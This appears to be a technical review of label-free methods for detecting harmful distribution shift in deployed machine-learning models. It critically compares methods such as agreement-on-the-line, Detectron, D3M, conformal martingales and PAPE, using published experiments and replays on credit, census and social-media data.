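Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a broad collection of data, and train it only briefly on their own task. Copies made this way may be too similar for agreement-on-the-line to work. Accuracy usually falls on new data, and agreement must fall with it for the accuracy and agreement lines to match, but near-identical copies keep agreeing.

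*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ. Each copy could start with different random values in its final layer, which turns the model's internal features into answers. It could also see the training data in a different order, or train on a different random 10% of the data. The table gives the errors in estimated performance as percentages of the true value. The image classifier is CLIP with only a new final layer trained, and the language models are GPT-2 and OPT.

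| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Inference between sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Random starting values in the final layer worked best on every task. With the other two methods, copies agreed almost as often on new data as on reference data, so the agreement line stayed close to the diagonal and the estimates were too optimistic. This differs from Jiang and colleagues' results on networks trained from scratch, where using different training data brought disagreement closest to error. The study gives no theoretical explanation for why the final layer matters.

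Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. Models fine-tuned from GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 all fell on roughly the same accuracy line, and their agreement followed that line. With these models combined, agreement-on-the-line had an error of 3.6% for questions about Reddit posts, compared with 9.2% for the difference of confidences and 19.1% for average thresholded confidence. Results for images were less clear. On ImageNetV2, average thresholded confidence had a lower error (3.0%) than agreement-on-the-line (8.4%). The comparison covers only shifts that pass the method's own check, which requires the agreement points to lie close to a line.

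The language models in these tests are old and small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters. Most of the tasks involved choosing a label or marking an answer in a passage, and none involved long-form writing. The study also found that agreement-on-the-line was unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning, so a team that only writes prompts for an existing model could not rely on it.

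## Experiments on alarms that should ignore harmless change

Researchers measure a monitor's false alarm rate by setting a threshold in advance, feeding the monitor batches of unlabelled cases and counting the alarms. Benchmark correlations do not provide this rate. A good monitor should raise no alarm when the data change without hurting the model.

### Testing the outputs for any change

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, uses only a classifier's outputs. On reference data, the analyst records how often the model gives each answer for each true label. Under label shift, the analyst can then solve for the new label frequencies, as in the lender's calculation. To raise an alarm, the analyst only has to compare the outputs from the two periods. Later experiments on this method have copied the set-up of *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 comparison of shift detectors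 by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton.

The alarm doesn't show whether a change is harmful. With a batch of 200 applicants, it would go off if the share of the lender's applicants who are self-employed dropped from 20% to 5%, even though accuracy would rise.

### How Detectron and D3M look for harm

Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan published in 2023, looks for a rival model similar to Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, which fits the old data but contradicts the deployed model on the new data. If such a rival exists, the training data do not settle the right answers for the new cases. The method has four steps:

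1. Take the deployed model's training data and a batch of new, unlabelled cases.
2. Train a rival to perform about as well as the deployed model on the training data while contradicting it on as many new cases as possible.
3. Do the same with batches of reference cases to find out how much disagreement is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new batch is unusually high by that standard.

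This means training a new model for every batch and keeping the training data at hand, which privacy rules may forbid. D3M, short for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring, avoids both. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes its three stages:

1. Train: the network gets a special last layer that produces a bell curve of plausible scores for each possible answer, instead of a single score. Averaging over the curves gives the deployed model's probabilities.
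2. Calibrate: the developers take a batch of reference cases and ignore the labels. For each case, they draw scores from the curves, convert them to probabilities and pick an answer at random with those probabilities. The share of cases on which these answers differ from the deployed model's is one disagreement rate. They repeat the draw 5,000 times and keep the highest rate. Doing this for 1,000 batches shows how high the maximum normally gets.
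3. Deploy: the monitor repeats the calculation on each new batch and raises an alarm if the maximum falls in the top 10% of the reference values.

If nothing changes, about 10% of batches should set off an alarm.

D3M's results depend closely on the model's confidence because of how it draws random answers. A temperature setting controls how random the answers are, and the developers left it at its neutral value for every data set except one of tissue slides. At that value, the probability that a drawn answer contradicts the model is one minus the model's confidence in that case. For 50 cases with a confidence of 90%, a draw contradicts the model on 5 cases on average, and the largest number of contradictions in any of 5,000 draws is usually 13 to 15. At a confidence of 80%, the average is 10 and the largest number is usually 20 to 22. D3M therefore raises an alarm mainly when confidence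 has fallen, and it cannot detect the lender's concept shift any better than mean confidence can.

The developers prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that searches through all rivals with an error no higher than the deployed model's. Their proof that disagreement indicates a loss of accuracy assumes that the relation between input and label has not changed. Even under this assumption, the method misses some harmful shifts. If the deployed model is wrong on 10% of reference cases, a rival with the same error rate may disagree with it on up to 20% of them. If one does, D3M would miss a shift that raises another rival's disagreement from 5% to 15%, however large the batch, because the first rival already disagreed on 20% before the shift. A more accurate deployed model lowers the 20% limit, so fewer shifts can be missed in this way.

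Under the theory, a shift also counts as harmful whenever suitable rivals disagree more on the new data, even if the deployed model still predicts those data correctly. The guarantee against false alarms does not cover such shifts. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem for Detectron with a model that makes no mistakes before or after a shift. The new data lie where the training data were sparse, so a rival can fit the old data and still contradict the model on the new data.

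### Detection rates on known harmful shifts

D3M's developers tested it on three shifts known to lower accuracy. In the first, they trained heart-disease models on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested them on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second shift was from CIFAR-10 to the newly collected CIFAR-10.1 images, and the third was from tissue slides from three hospitals to slides from a fourth. The table gives detection rates for batches of 50 cases with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%.

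| Method | What it examines | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box shift detection | The model's outputs | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | Entropy of predictions from several networks | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Classifier two-sample test | Whether a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Detectron | Disagreement with a trained rival | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
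| D3M | Disagreement with random draws | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

A monitor that raised alarms at random in 10% of batches would score 0.10. Black-box shift detection was therefore hardly better than chance on CIFAR-10.1, while Detectron and D3M detected most of the harmed batches. On the heart-disease data, the classifier test beat both, although it checks only for change. With batches of ten, D3M's rate was 0.89 for the change of hospital but 0.38 and 0.40 for the other two shifts, for which it needed more cases.

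D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. On the heart-disease data, its detection rate of 0.69 had a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten runs, so a hospital that trained one monitor might get one that catches nearly all harmed batches or only a third of them. With 200 cases per batch, the rate was 0.99 and the standard deviation only 0.01. The margins reported for the other methods are much smaller, but they match what chance would produce when testing 100 batches, so they may not include differences between training runs.

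Two choices probably make D3M's figures optimistic. The developers counted only runs whose false alarm rate on unused reference data was below 10%, and kept training until they had ten such runs. A monitoring team could apply the same check before deployment. The developers also chose D3M's settings partly to maximize its detection rate on the shifted data, which a team could not do because it would not have examples of the next harmful shift.

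### Hospital records with harmless and harmful change

All three shifts in the table were harmful, so a monitor could not benefit from ignoring harmless ones. The developers tested for that benefit on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a model that used 900 features to predict death within 14 days.

The test of harmless change used a model trained on older records and run on successive half-years from 2018 to 2021. The death rate varied between 2.95% and 4.50% over this period, but the model's performance barely fell. D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the methods it was compared with. The test of harmful change used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, with a growing share of the test patients replaced by people over 85. Within 14 days, 0.82% of the younger group died, compared with 7.82% of the older group. Performance dropped clearly as the share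 of older patients grew. Every method detected this shift, so D3M did better than the others only on the harmless change.

The two tests differ in the size of the change as well as in its harm. Replacing patients under 53 with patients over 85 alters almost every feature, while data from consecutive half-years at the same hospitals are much alike. A monitor that reacted to any change above a certain size would pass both tests. To show whether a monitor responds to harm or only to size, an experiment would need a large harmless shift and a small harmful one.

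### Testing the same model every week

A false alarm rate of 10% applies to one batch. A team that tests a new batch every week would have a 99.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed, assuming that the weeks are independent. At a 5% rate, the chance would still be 93%. The team could wait for more data and test again, but each extra test is another opportunity for a false alarm.

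Sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas built one in 2022 for teams that get labels immediately. Their method uses a confidence sequence, a margin of error that is wide enough to hold at all times at once with a stated probability. The team tracks the model's average error since deployment and raises an alarm when

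lower bound on the average error since deployment > upper bound on the reference error + tolerance

Amoukou and colleagues explain that this needs no assumption about the kind of shift. But an average since deployment reacts slowly. If the lender's model has an error of 8% on its first 1,000 applicants and 16% after that, and the tolerance is three points, the average has to pass 11%. That takes another 600 applicants, even if the error is known exactly. If the error rises after the first 10,000 applicants instead, it takes another 6,000.

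### Counting cases with a high estimated error

Amoukou and colleagues adapted the test for use without labels. They train a second model on labelled data to predict the first model's error on each case. These predictions only need to separate cases with high errors from the rest, whereas putting them straight into the rule above would require them to be accurate. The analyst uses labelled reference cases to choose one threshold for the true error and one for the predicted error. The analyst picks the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while fewer than 20% of flagged cases have a low true error.

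Suppose 12% of the lender's reference cases have a high error. The second model flags 10% of all cases, of which 9 points really have a high error and 1 point does not. In the new period, it flags 15%. The rule assumes that false flags are no more common than before, so it subtracts 1 point and concludes that at least 14% of new cases have a high error. The two versions of the test compare this figure with different baselines. With a tolerance of three points, and leaving out the margins for chance,

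- the first version raises an alarm if 14% > 12% + 3%, which is false;
- the second version raises an alarm if 14% > 9% + 3%, which is true.

The first version compares a figure that leaves out missed errors with a baseline that includes them, so it detects less. The second version's baseline includes only the high errors that the second model caught in the reference data. Moving the 1 point to the other side gives 15% > 10% + 3%, so the second version checks whether the share of flagged cases has risen by more than the tolerance.

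The guarantee on false alarms assumes that, over the whole monitoring period, the share of all cases that the second model flags wrongly does not exceed its reference value. In the experiments, this assumption held about half the time, and where it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. But it can fail even in an ordinary covariate shift. If the flagged group doubles from 10% to 20% of cases and the same proportion of flags is wrong, the share of all cases flagged wrongly also doubles. The assumption also doesn't help the test detect concept shift.

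Weak error predictions were good enough for the task. Amoukou and colleagues used four tabular data sets on house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and health. They removed most training cases on one side of a feature's median, or all cases in one category, and gradually brought them back during monitoring. The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors (R² below 0.3) but still caught 40% to 90% of the high errors. Almost always, fewer than a quarter of the cases they flagged in the new period had a low error.

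Across all these shifts, the second version detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, applied directly to the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These rates are less comparable than they look, because Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if the same type of test raised an alarm when given the true errors. This made 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts harmful for the first pair of rates but only 1,218 for the second.

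They also trained an income model for each US state on 2014 census data and then switched it to data from other states and years. Any increase in error counted as harm. Their test detected 48% of the harmful switches, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, its alarms came about 430 cases after the switch. The version with predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful switches. Some of the switches that their test missed may have increased error only slightly, which would make the misses less serious.

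In a comparison on the health data, Detectron caught 96–98% of harmful shifts using batches of 2,000 cases or more, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' test caught 40–74% of harmful shifts, and 2–4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised alarms in 66% of batches of 100 and 88% of batches of 1,000 before the data had changed. A test calibrated on reference data should not raise alarms that often on unchanged data, so part of the result may come from how Amoukou and colleagues set up Detectron.

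### Betting against the absence of change

Conformal test martingales are another way to test continuously. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a series of bets. The monitor gives each case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the true value. It then computes a p-value, the share of cases so far with a score at least as high, breaking ties at random. If the data have not changed, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

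The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that new cases will look strange, so that p-values will be low. After each case, it multiplies the stake by

1 − (p − 0.5)

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the factors average 1, and the probability that the stake ever grows to c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An alarm that goes off at 20 times the starting stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. If every new p-value were 0.3, the stake would grow by 20% per case and reach that threshold after 17 cases. In practice, the monitor splits its stake between bets on low p-values, bets on high p-values and no bet.

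An ordinary martingale of this kind also reacts to harmless change. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. Young adults are common in the training data and easier to predict, so no alarm is necessary. Their weighted version gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new patients when computing p-values, so the p-values stay evenly spread under a mild covariate shift. If the new patients are much older than any in the reference data, reweighting fails and the martingale grows. It also grows if a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, because the relation between input and label has changed.

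A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, the likely cause is concept shift. The guarantee solves the problem of repeated testing, but the main monitor computes its scores from true labels, so a lender that waits 18 months for them could not use it in the meantime. Only the input monitor works without labels, and on its own it can detect that the inputs have changed but not whether the change harms the model's performance.

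### Using a few labels to secure the guarantee

Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines a few true labels with many unlabelled cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply provisional labels and then correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form,

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases by provisional labels + (true error − error by provisional labels) on labelled cases

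Suppose a model's error is 10% when measured against provisional labels on 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, its error is 15% against the true labels and 11% against the provisional ones. The estimate is 10 + (15 − 11) = 14%. If the labelled cases are a random sample of the same data, poor provisional labels make the estimate less precise but don't introduce systematic error. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the weight of the provisional labels according to how useful they have been so far.

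They put these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, which limits false alarms without any assumption about the shift. The method can therefore handle concept shift, which no label-free method can. The main experiments allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Each time step provided 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Test | Loss passes the tolerance | Alarm with both kinds of case | Alarm with labelled cases only |
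| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| A language model given harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

A label-free monitor raised no alarm in the image test. The unlabelled cases shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first test and from 250 to 220 in the second, so detection depended mostly on the true labels. In the question test, better provisional labels moved the average alarm from step 509, when a small language model supplied them, to step 450, when GPT-4.1 did.

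The method works only where someone can find out the right answer quickly, which rules out a loan granted last week.

### Unfamiliar data that do no harm

A simulation study of mobile networks shows that a test for change can be very bad at detecting harm. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) monitored a neural network that estimates how a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver. They set each monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of time windows under one familiar type of radio conditions, then tested it under others.

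One monitor measured activation drift, which is how far the network's internal activity has moved from its usual pattern. Under one type of conditions absent from the network's training, it flagged 59% of windows, although the network's error was between 1% lower and 9% higher than normal. It also missed a real loss of accuracy when users moved faster under the type of conditions seen in training. A monitor of input drift flagged 43% of windows in another harmless case but only 13% in one where accuracy had fallen sharply.

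The third monitor measured error more directly. Phones send pilots, signals that the receiver knows in advance, and the network estimates the radio channel from them. Darabi and colleagues hid a quarter of the pilots from the network, had it reconstruct the channel at those points, and compared the result with noisy measurements from the hidden pilots. The next table covers all the conditions they tried. Harmful windows had an error at least 50% above normal, and harmless ones at most 20% above.

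| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

All three monitors had the same 5% setting, so a false alarm rate measured on unchanged data is a poor guide to how a monitor will behave when the data change harmlessly. Averaging over five windows sharpened the contrast. The hidden-pilot monitor then flagged 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones, while the other two flagged 60% and 53% of the harmless ones.

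Hidden pilots provide a noisy version of the right answer, so they are effectively labels. Most models have nothing comparable, which makes the study better evidence against drift monitors than for label-free monitoring. Even an accurate error estimate did not always lead to the right decision. When Darabi and colleagues used the estimate to choose between the network and a conventional method, 33–39% of data blocks failed in one test, compared with 16–17% for the conventional method alone. The network's errors were smaller on average but disrupted decoding more.

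For repeated testing, they used a cumulative sum, which adds each window's estimated error, minus the normal error and a small allowance, to a running total. The total restarts from zero whenever it would become negative, so a long good period does not delay the next alarm, whereas it would if the alarm used an average since deployment. The threshold is supposed to guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms. With 100 windows of reference data, it did so in 113 of 135 settings. The failures came partly from occasional errors far larger than the formula allowed for. A threshold based on the observed spread of errors succeeded in 128 settings with 100 reference windows and in all 135 with 200, but it slowed detection.

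### Warnings before accuracy falls

All the monitors described so far detect harm after it has begun. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tried to predict it beforehand, but during training instead of deployment. Monin trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the correct group. During training, many networks began to rely on the pixel and did worse on images without it. A simple predictor used the last 100 training steps to estimate whether a lasting gap in accuracy would appear within the next 200.

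On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, the predictor was right 74% of the time for new training runs. With only confidence and entropy, it was right 66% of the time, and 65% of the time on a different type of network without retraining. Recent history mattered more than current values. For networks that never developed a gap, a predictor using only current values gave false warnings in 75–82% of the periods it examined, compared with about 3% when it used averages, trends and variability over the last 100 steps.

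This study shows that a model's outputs can contain a warning before accuracy falls, in a case where the cause was known and simple, but it does not measure lead time without target labels. Monin used labelled clean images to determine when each gap appeared, to choose which runs to learn from and to train the predictor, although the predictor uses no clean images when it runs. The 200 steps are also a stage in a network's training, not an interval before real outcomes arrive. The networks changed while the two sets of images stayed the same, so the experiment differs from deployment, where a fixed model receives changing data.

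### How many alarms are real

A monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate do not reveal how often its alarms are right. That also depends on how common harm is. Suppose 5% of batches are harmed and a monitor has D3M's detection rate of 0.74 on CIFAR-10.1 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. Among 1,000 batches,

- 50 are harmed, and the monitor flags 0.74 × 50 = 37 of them;
- 950 are not harmed, and the monitor flags 0.10 × 950 = 95 of them.

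Of the 132 alarms, 37 (about 28%) are real. The next table repeats the calculation for other results from this section. The 10% false alarm rates are the rates permitted on unchanged data, so harmless changes could make the true figures worse.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box shift detection, CIFAR-10.1, 50 cases | 0.12 | 0.10 | 6% |
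| D3M, CIFAR-10.1, 50 cases | 0.74 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Detectron, CIFAR-10.1, 50 cases | 0.83 | 0.10 | 30% |
| D3M, CIFAR-10.1, 200 cases | 0.99 | 0.10 | 34% |
| Activation drift, radio conditions | 0.58 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Hidden pilots, radio conditions | 0.82 | 0.09 | 32% |

Catching nearly every harmed batch would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 28% to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 66%, with the detection rate kept at 0.74. The share also depends on how often harm occurs. At D3M's rates for 50 cases, it would be 7% if 1% of batches were harmed and 76% if 30% were. Harmful shifts were common in the tests by Amoukou and colleagues, which is one reason the shares of false alarms they report do not carry over to other settings.

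An alarm that is wrong 72% of the time is a poor reason to retrain a model or switch it off, but it can still help a team choose which batches to label. If the team labelled cases from only the 132 flagged batches, 13% of the total, it would find 37 of the 50 harmed ones. Of the 868 batches without an alarm, 13 (1.5%) would be harmed.

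## Replays of recorded data in credit, census and online text

In a replay, researchers train a model on an early period of recorded data and run it on later periods in order. The monitor gets only the data that would have been available at the time, and the researchers use the later labels only to score the monitor. The changes in a replay really happened, so they are more realistic in kind and size than shifts made in a laboratory. In the largest replay described here, which used US census data, the best method typically estimated accuracy to within about one percentage point.

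### How PAPE works

That method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), builds on confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). CBPE uses labelled reference data to calibrate a model's scores, then estimates performance from the calibrated scores of the new cases. However, a covariate shift can break the calibration.

Suppose a lender's model ignores home ownership and gives 1,000 reference applicants the same 10% risk of default. Half of them rent and half own their homes, and 15% of the renters and 5% of the owners default, so the score is correct on average. If 800 of the next 1,000 applicants with this score are renters, the true default rate is 13%, although neither group has become riskier, and CBPE would still use 10%.

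PAPE corrects the score for the new mix of applicants. Białek and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Collect labelled reference cases and a batch of new, unlabelled cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart from their inputs. In the example, 800 of the 1,300 renters are new, so it gives a renter a probability h of 61.5% of being new.
3. Give each reference case the weight (number of reference cases / number of new cases) × h / (1 − h). This is 1.6 for renters and 0.4 for owners.
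4. Recalibrate the model's scores on the weighted reference cases. The weighted default rate is (500 × 1.6 × 15% + 500 × 0.4 × 5%) / 1,000 = 13%, so a score of 10% now becomes 13%.
5. Apply the recalibrated scores to the new cases and estimate performance as CBPE does.

The last step can estimate precision and recall as well as accuracy. If the model flags 100 applicants as likely defaulters and their recalibrated risks add up to 60, it has an expected 60 true positives and an estimated precision of 60%. If the risks of all the other applicants add up to 40, the model has missed an expected 40 defaulters, so its estimated recall is also 60%. PAPE uses the recalibrated risks only for monitoring and doesn't change the deployed model.

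Plain reweighting applies the same weights directly to whether the model was right or wrong on each reference case, scored as 1 or 0, so a few heavily weighted cases can change the estimate a lot. PAPE replaces these scores with probabilities, which removes some of the chance variation.

Like plain reweighting, PAPE assumes covariate shift and needs reference cases for every kind of input. Białek and colleagues expect it to work best with few features, because the weights become hard to estimate when there are many.

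### The census replay

Białek and colleagues used five yes-or-no prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as whether a person has a job or a high income. For each task and each of the 50 states, they trained five types of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on labelled data from 2016, and ran the models and estimators on data from 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. They removed dataset-model pairs that had too little reference data or a model that ranked people worse than chance, which left 959 pairs and 36,557 batches.

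The table gives each method's average error, measured in standard errors. One standard error is how much a metric typically varies between random batches of 2,000 reference cases. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is about 0.9 percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume that performance has not changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
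| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Reweighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Reverse testing trains a new model on the deployed model's predictions for the new data, then checks how well the new model does on the labelled reference data.

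If performance had been stable, assuming no change would have given an average error of about 0.8 from chance alone. PAPE's error for accuracy, 0.97, is close to that. At 80% accuracy, an error of 0.97 is about 0.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful to a lender with a three-point tolerance.

PAPE's lead over the simpler methods is small on average. For accuracy, it beat reweighting by 0.07 standard errors, or less than 0.1 points at 80% accuracy. The difference is statistically significant, but with 36,557 batches even a trivial difference would be. PAPE's lead is larger in root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors and was 1.28 for PAPE and 1.75 for CBPE. When performance changed by less than two standard errors, it was accurate enough to assume that it hadn't changed, and PAPE was most useful when the change was large.

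The methods rank differently here than on images. Confidence optimal transport was among the better methods in Li and colleagues' comparison, but on census data it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Białek and colleagues also tested the methods on eight data sets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with shifts between groups such as regions or schools. These shifts may change the relation between input and label. PAPE still had the lowest error in estimating accuracy, but its error rose to 1.52. The error was 1.59 for reweighting, 1.79 for CBPE and 2.11 for assuming no change. Estimation may be harder in practice, because the estimators were fitted on labelled data that included cases from the new groups, which a team waiting for labels would not have.

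Three of PAPE's four authors work for NannyML, a company that sells model monitoring, and they set up the rival methods. Some of their choices put the rivals at a disadvantage. They fitted the difference-of-confidences method on random resamples of the reference data, which contain little real shift. They also adapted two methods designed for accuracy to estimate AUROC and F1, so the accuracy column is the fairest comparison. Kuberski, one of PAPE's authors, also worked on the astronomy study that tracked F1 with calibrated confidence, so that study is not independent evidence for this family of methods either. The census data are public, so outside researchers could repeat the comparison with their own versions of the rivals.

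### Predicting performance from drift alone

In 2024, NannyML tried the simpler approach of predicting performance from the size of the change in the data, using 580 dataset-model pairs. Its *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels* reports that measures of input drift cannot accurately quantify the effect on performance, even when combined in complex models.

The PSI measures the size of a change but not its direction, as the invented lender shows. If the self-employed share of its applicants falls from 20% to 5%, the PSI of its scores is 0.234 and accuracy rises from 92% to 94.3%. If the share instead rises to 42%, the PSI is the same but accuracy falls to 88.7%, so no formula based on the PSI alone could predict both results.

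NannyML has a commercial interest in showing that performance estimates beat drift measures, although it also offers tools for detecting drift. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, argue for a more modest use of drift signals, as a prompt to investigate. They point out that CBPE can indicate that performance is getting worse, but not why, or which features or groups are responsible. A shift in one feature at least gives an analyst a place to start investigating.

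Their framework calls for an audit if any of four checks fails. One tests for drift in the inputs, one uses CBPE, and two compare explanations of the model's predictions. They are outside users of NannyML's software, but their use of it is weaker evidence for CBPE than an outside comparison with rival methods would be. If each check had a 5% false alarm rate and the checks were independent, the rule would trigger an audit in 19% of harmless periods.

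McUDI, an indicator published in 2024, signals when models that predict disk and job failures in large computer systems need retraining. Its developers report that following the signal instead of a fixed schedule saved about 260,000 disk labels and 30,000 job labels, with similar performance. This is evidence that a label-free signal can reduce labelling work, which is a different benefit from early warning.

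Investigation is especially useful when the recorded data are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* covers cases in which a population change and data-quality problems occur together. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are now self-employed, but a software fault records two-fifths of them as salaried. The recorded self-employed share is then 30%, so reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of 90.5%, while the true accuracy is 87.5%. The estimate misses two-thirds of the loss in accuracy, and collecting more unlabelled data would not correct it.

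### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov ran a monitor on 1.37 million Lending Club loans from 2008 to 2018. He trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans and compared each later year with 2008. The monitor raised a flag when the PSI of the scores or features passed 0.25, normalised entropy passed 0.5, or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between confidence distributions passed 0.15. The table shows selected years with no artificial changes.

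| Year | Default rate | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence distance | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.611 | 0.069 | 2 of 4 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 | 0.641 | 0.152 | 3 of 4 |
| 2012 | 16% | 0.489 | 1.647 | 0.701 | 0.261 | 4 of 4 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 | 4 of 4 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.817 | 1.683 | 0.716 | 0.313 | 4 of 4 |

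From 2012 on, every signal was over its threshold in every year, so the combined alarm could not rise further. Feature PSI and three of the signals in the table were lower in 2017 than in 2013, although the default rate had risen from 16% to 27%.

The entropy threshold of 0.5 was also too low for these data. A model that gave every borrower the average risk would exceed it at any default rate between 11% and 89%, and the default rate was at least 13% in every year after 2008. The flag could therefore be triggered even if the data had not changed.

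The study's four metrics do not include the model's accuracy. The alarms may have been right, since a model trained on 2008 loans could well have deteriorated by 2012, but the replay gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Solozobov calls the fixed 2008 baseline a stress test. On a fraud dataset covering only 182 days, feature PSI stayed below 0.07.

He then added random noise to income, debt-to-income ratio and use of revolving credit. By 2013, the noise's standard deviation was twice that of the feature it was added to. The noise raised that year's score PSI from 1.029 to 1.211 and its feature PSI from 1.890 to 1.944. But entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.736 and the confidence distance fell from 0.406 to 0.380, so two of the four signals moved towards normal.

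Across all years, the noise raised feature PSI by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92. Solozobov concludes that the raw signals can distinguish injected damage from natural drift, but acknowledges that he could measure these increases only because he had a clean copy of each year. A lender would have only the noisy version. In 2013, the noise added 0.18 to the score PSI, while natural change since the year before had added 0.54. The combined alarm differed from its clean value only in 2011, when the noise pushed the score PSI over its threshold.

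In the concept-shift test on the same loans, Solozobov flipped up to 25% of the default labels, which by design could not change any signal. At a default rate of 16%, flipping a random quarter of the labels would raise the rate to 33%.

### Telegram and Reddit messages

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) replayed 36,642 Reddit posts about climate and 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. The models predicted from the text alone whether a Reddit post would get many upvotes or a Telegram message would be heavily forwarded. Each model trained on 4,000 items from the first period and then stayed fixed.

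The main signal was mean uncertainty (one minus mean confidence). Input drift measures how well a classifier can tell a month's messages from January's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The table gives the results for Telegram.

| Month in 2026 | Input drift | Mean uncertainty | True error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 0.198 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| February | 0.403 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| March | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.275 |
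| April | 0.646 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| May | 0.572 | 0.242 | 0.346 |

The model's uncertainty rose until March, then fell slightly by May while its error rose another 7 points. The difference of confidences method would have estimated May's error at 0.134 + (0.242 − 0.212) = 16.4%, less than half the true 34.6%.

Input drift also peaked in March. The messages then became more like January's again while the model's predictions got worse. A change in what readers chose to forward could explain this and would be a concept shift, but the study does not test this explanation.

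Shakhovska and colleagues describe a monitor that combines uncertainty, input drift and the stability of the model's explanations, but the correlations they report match the figures for uncertainty alone. Adding the other signals would not have prevented the fall after March, because input drift also fell and their measure of explanation stability had the same value every month.

They report a rank correlation between uncertainty and error of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, and each correlation was calculated from five periods. Five values have 120 possible orders, of which 21 give a correlation of at least 0.60, so a correlation that high would occur by chance 17.5% of the time. The probability of getting at least 0.90 by chance is 4.2%.

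Even the higher correlation is weak evidence, because the error rose in every period in both collections. Any quantity that rises steadily over time, such as the number of months since training, would correlate perfectly with the error. A replay needs periods in which accuracy recovers to show that a signal tracks accuracy and not just time.

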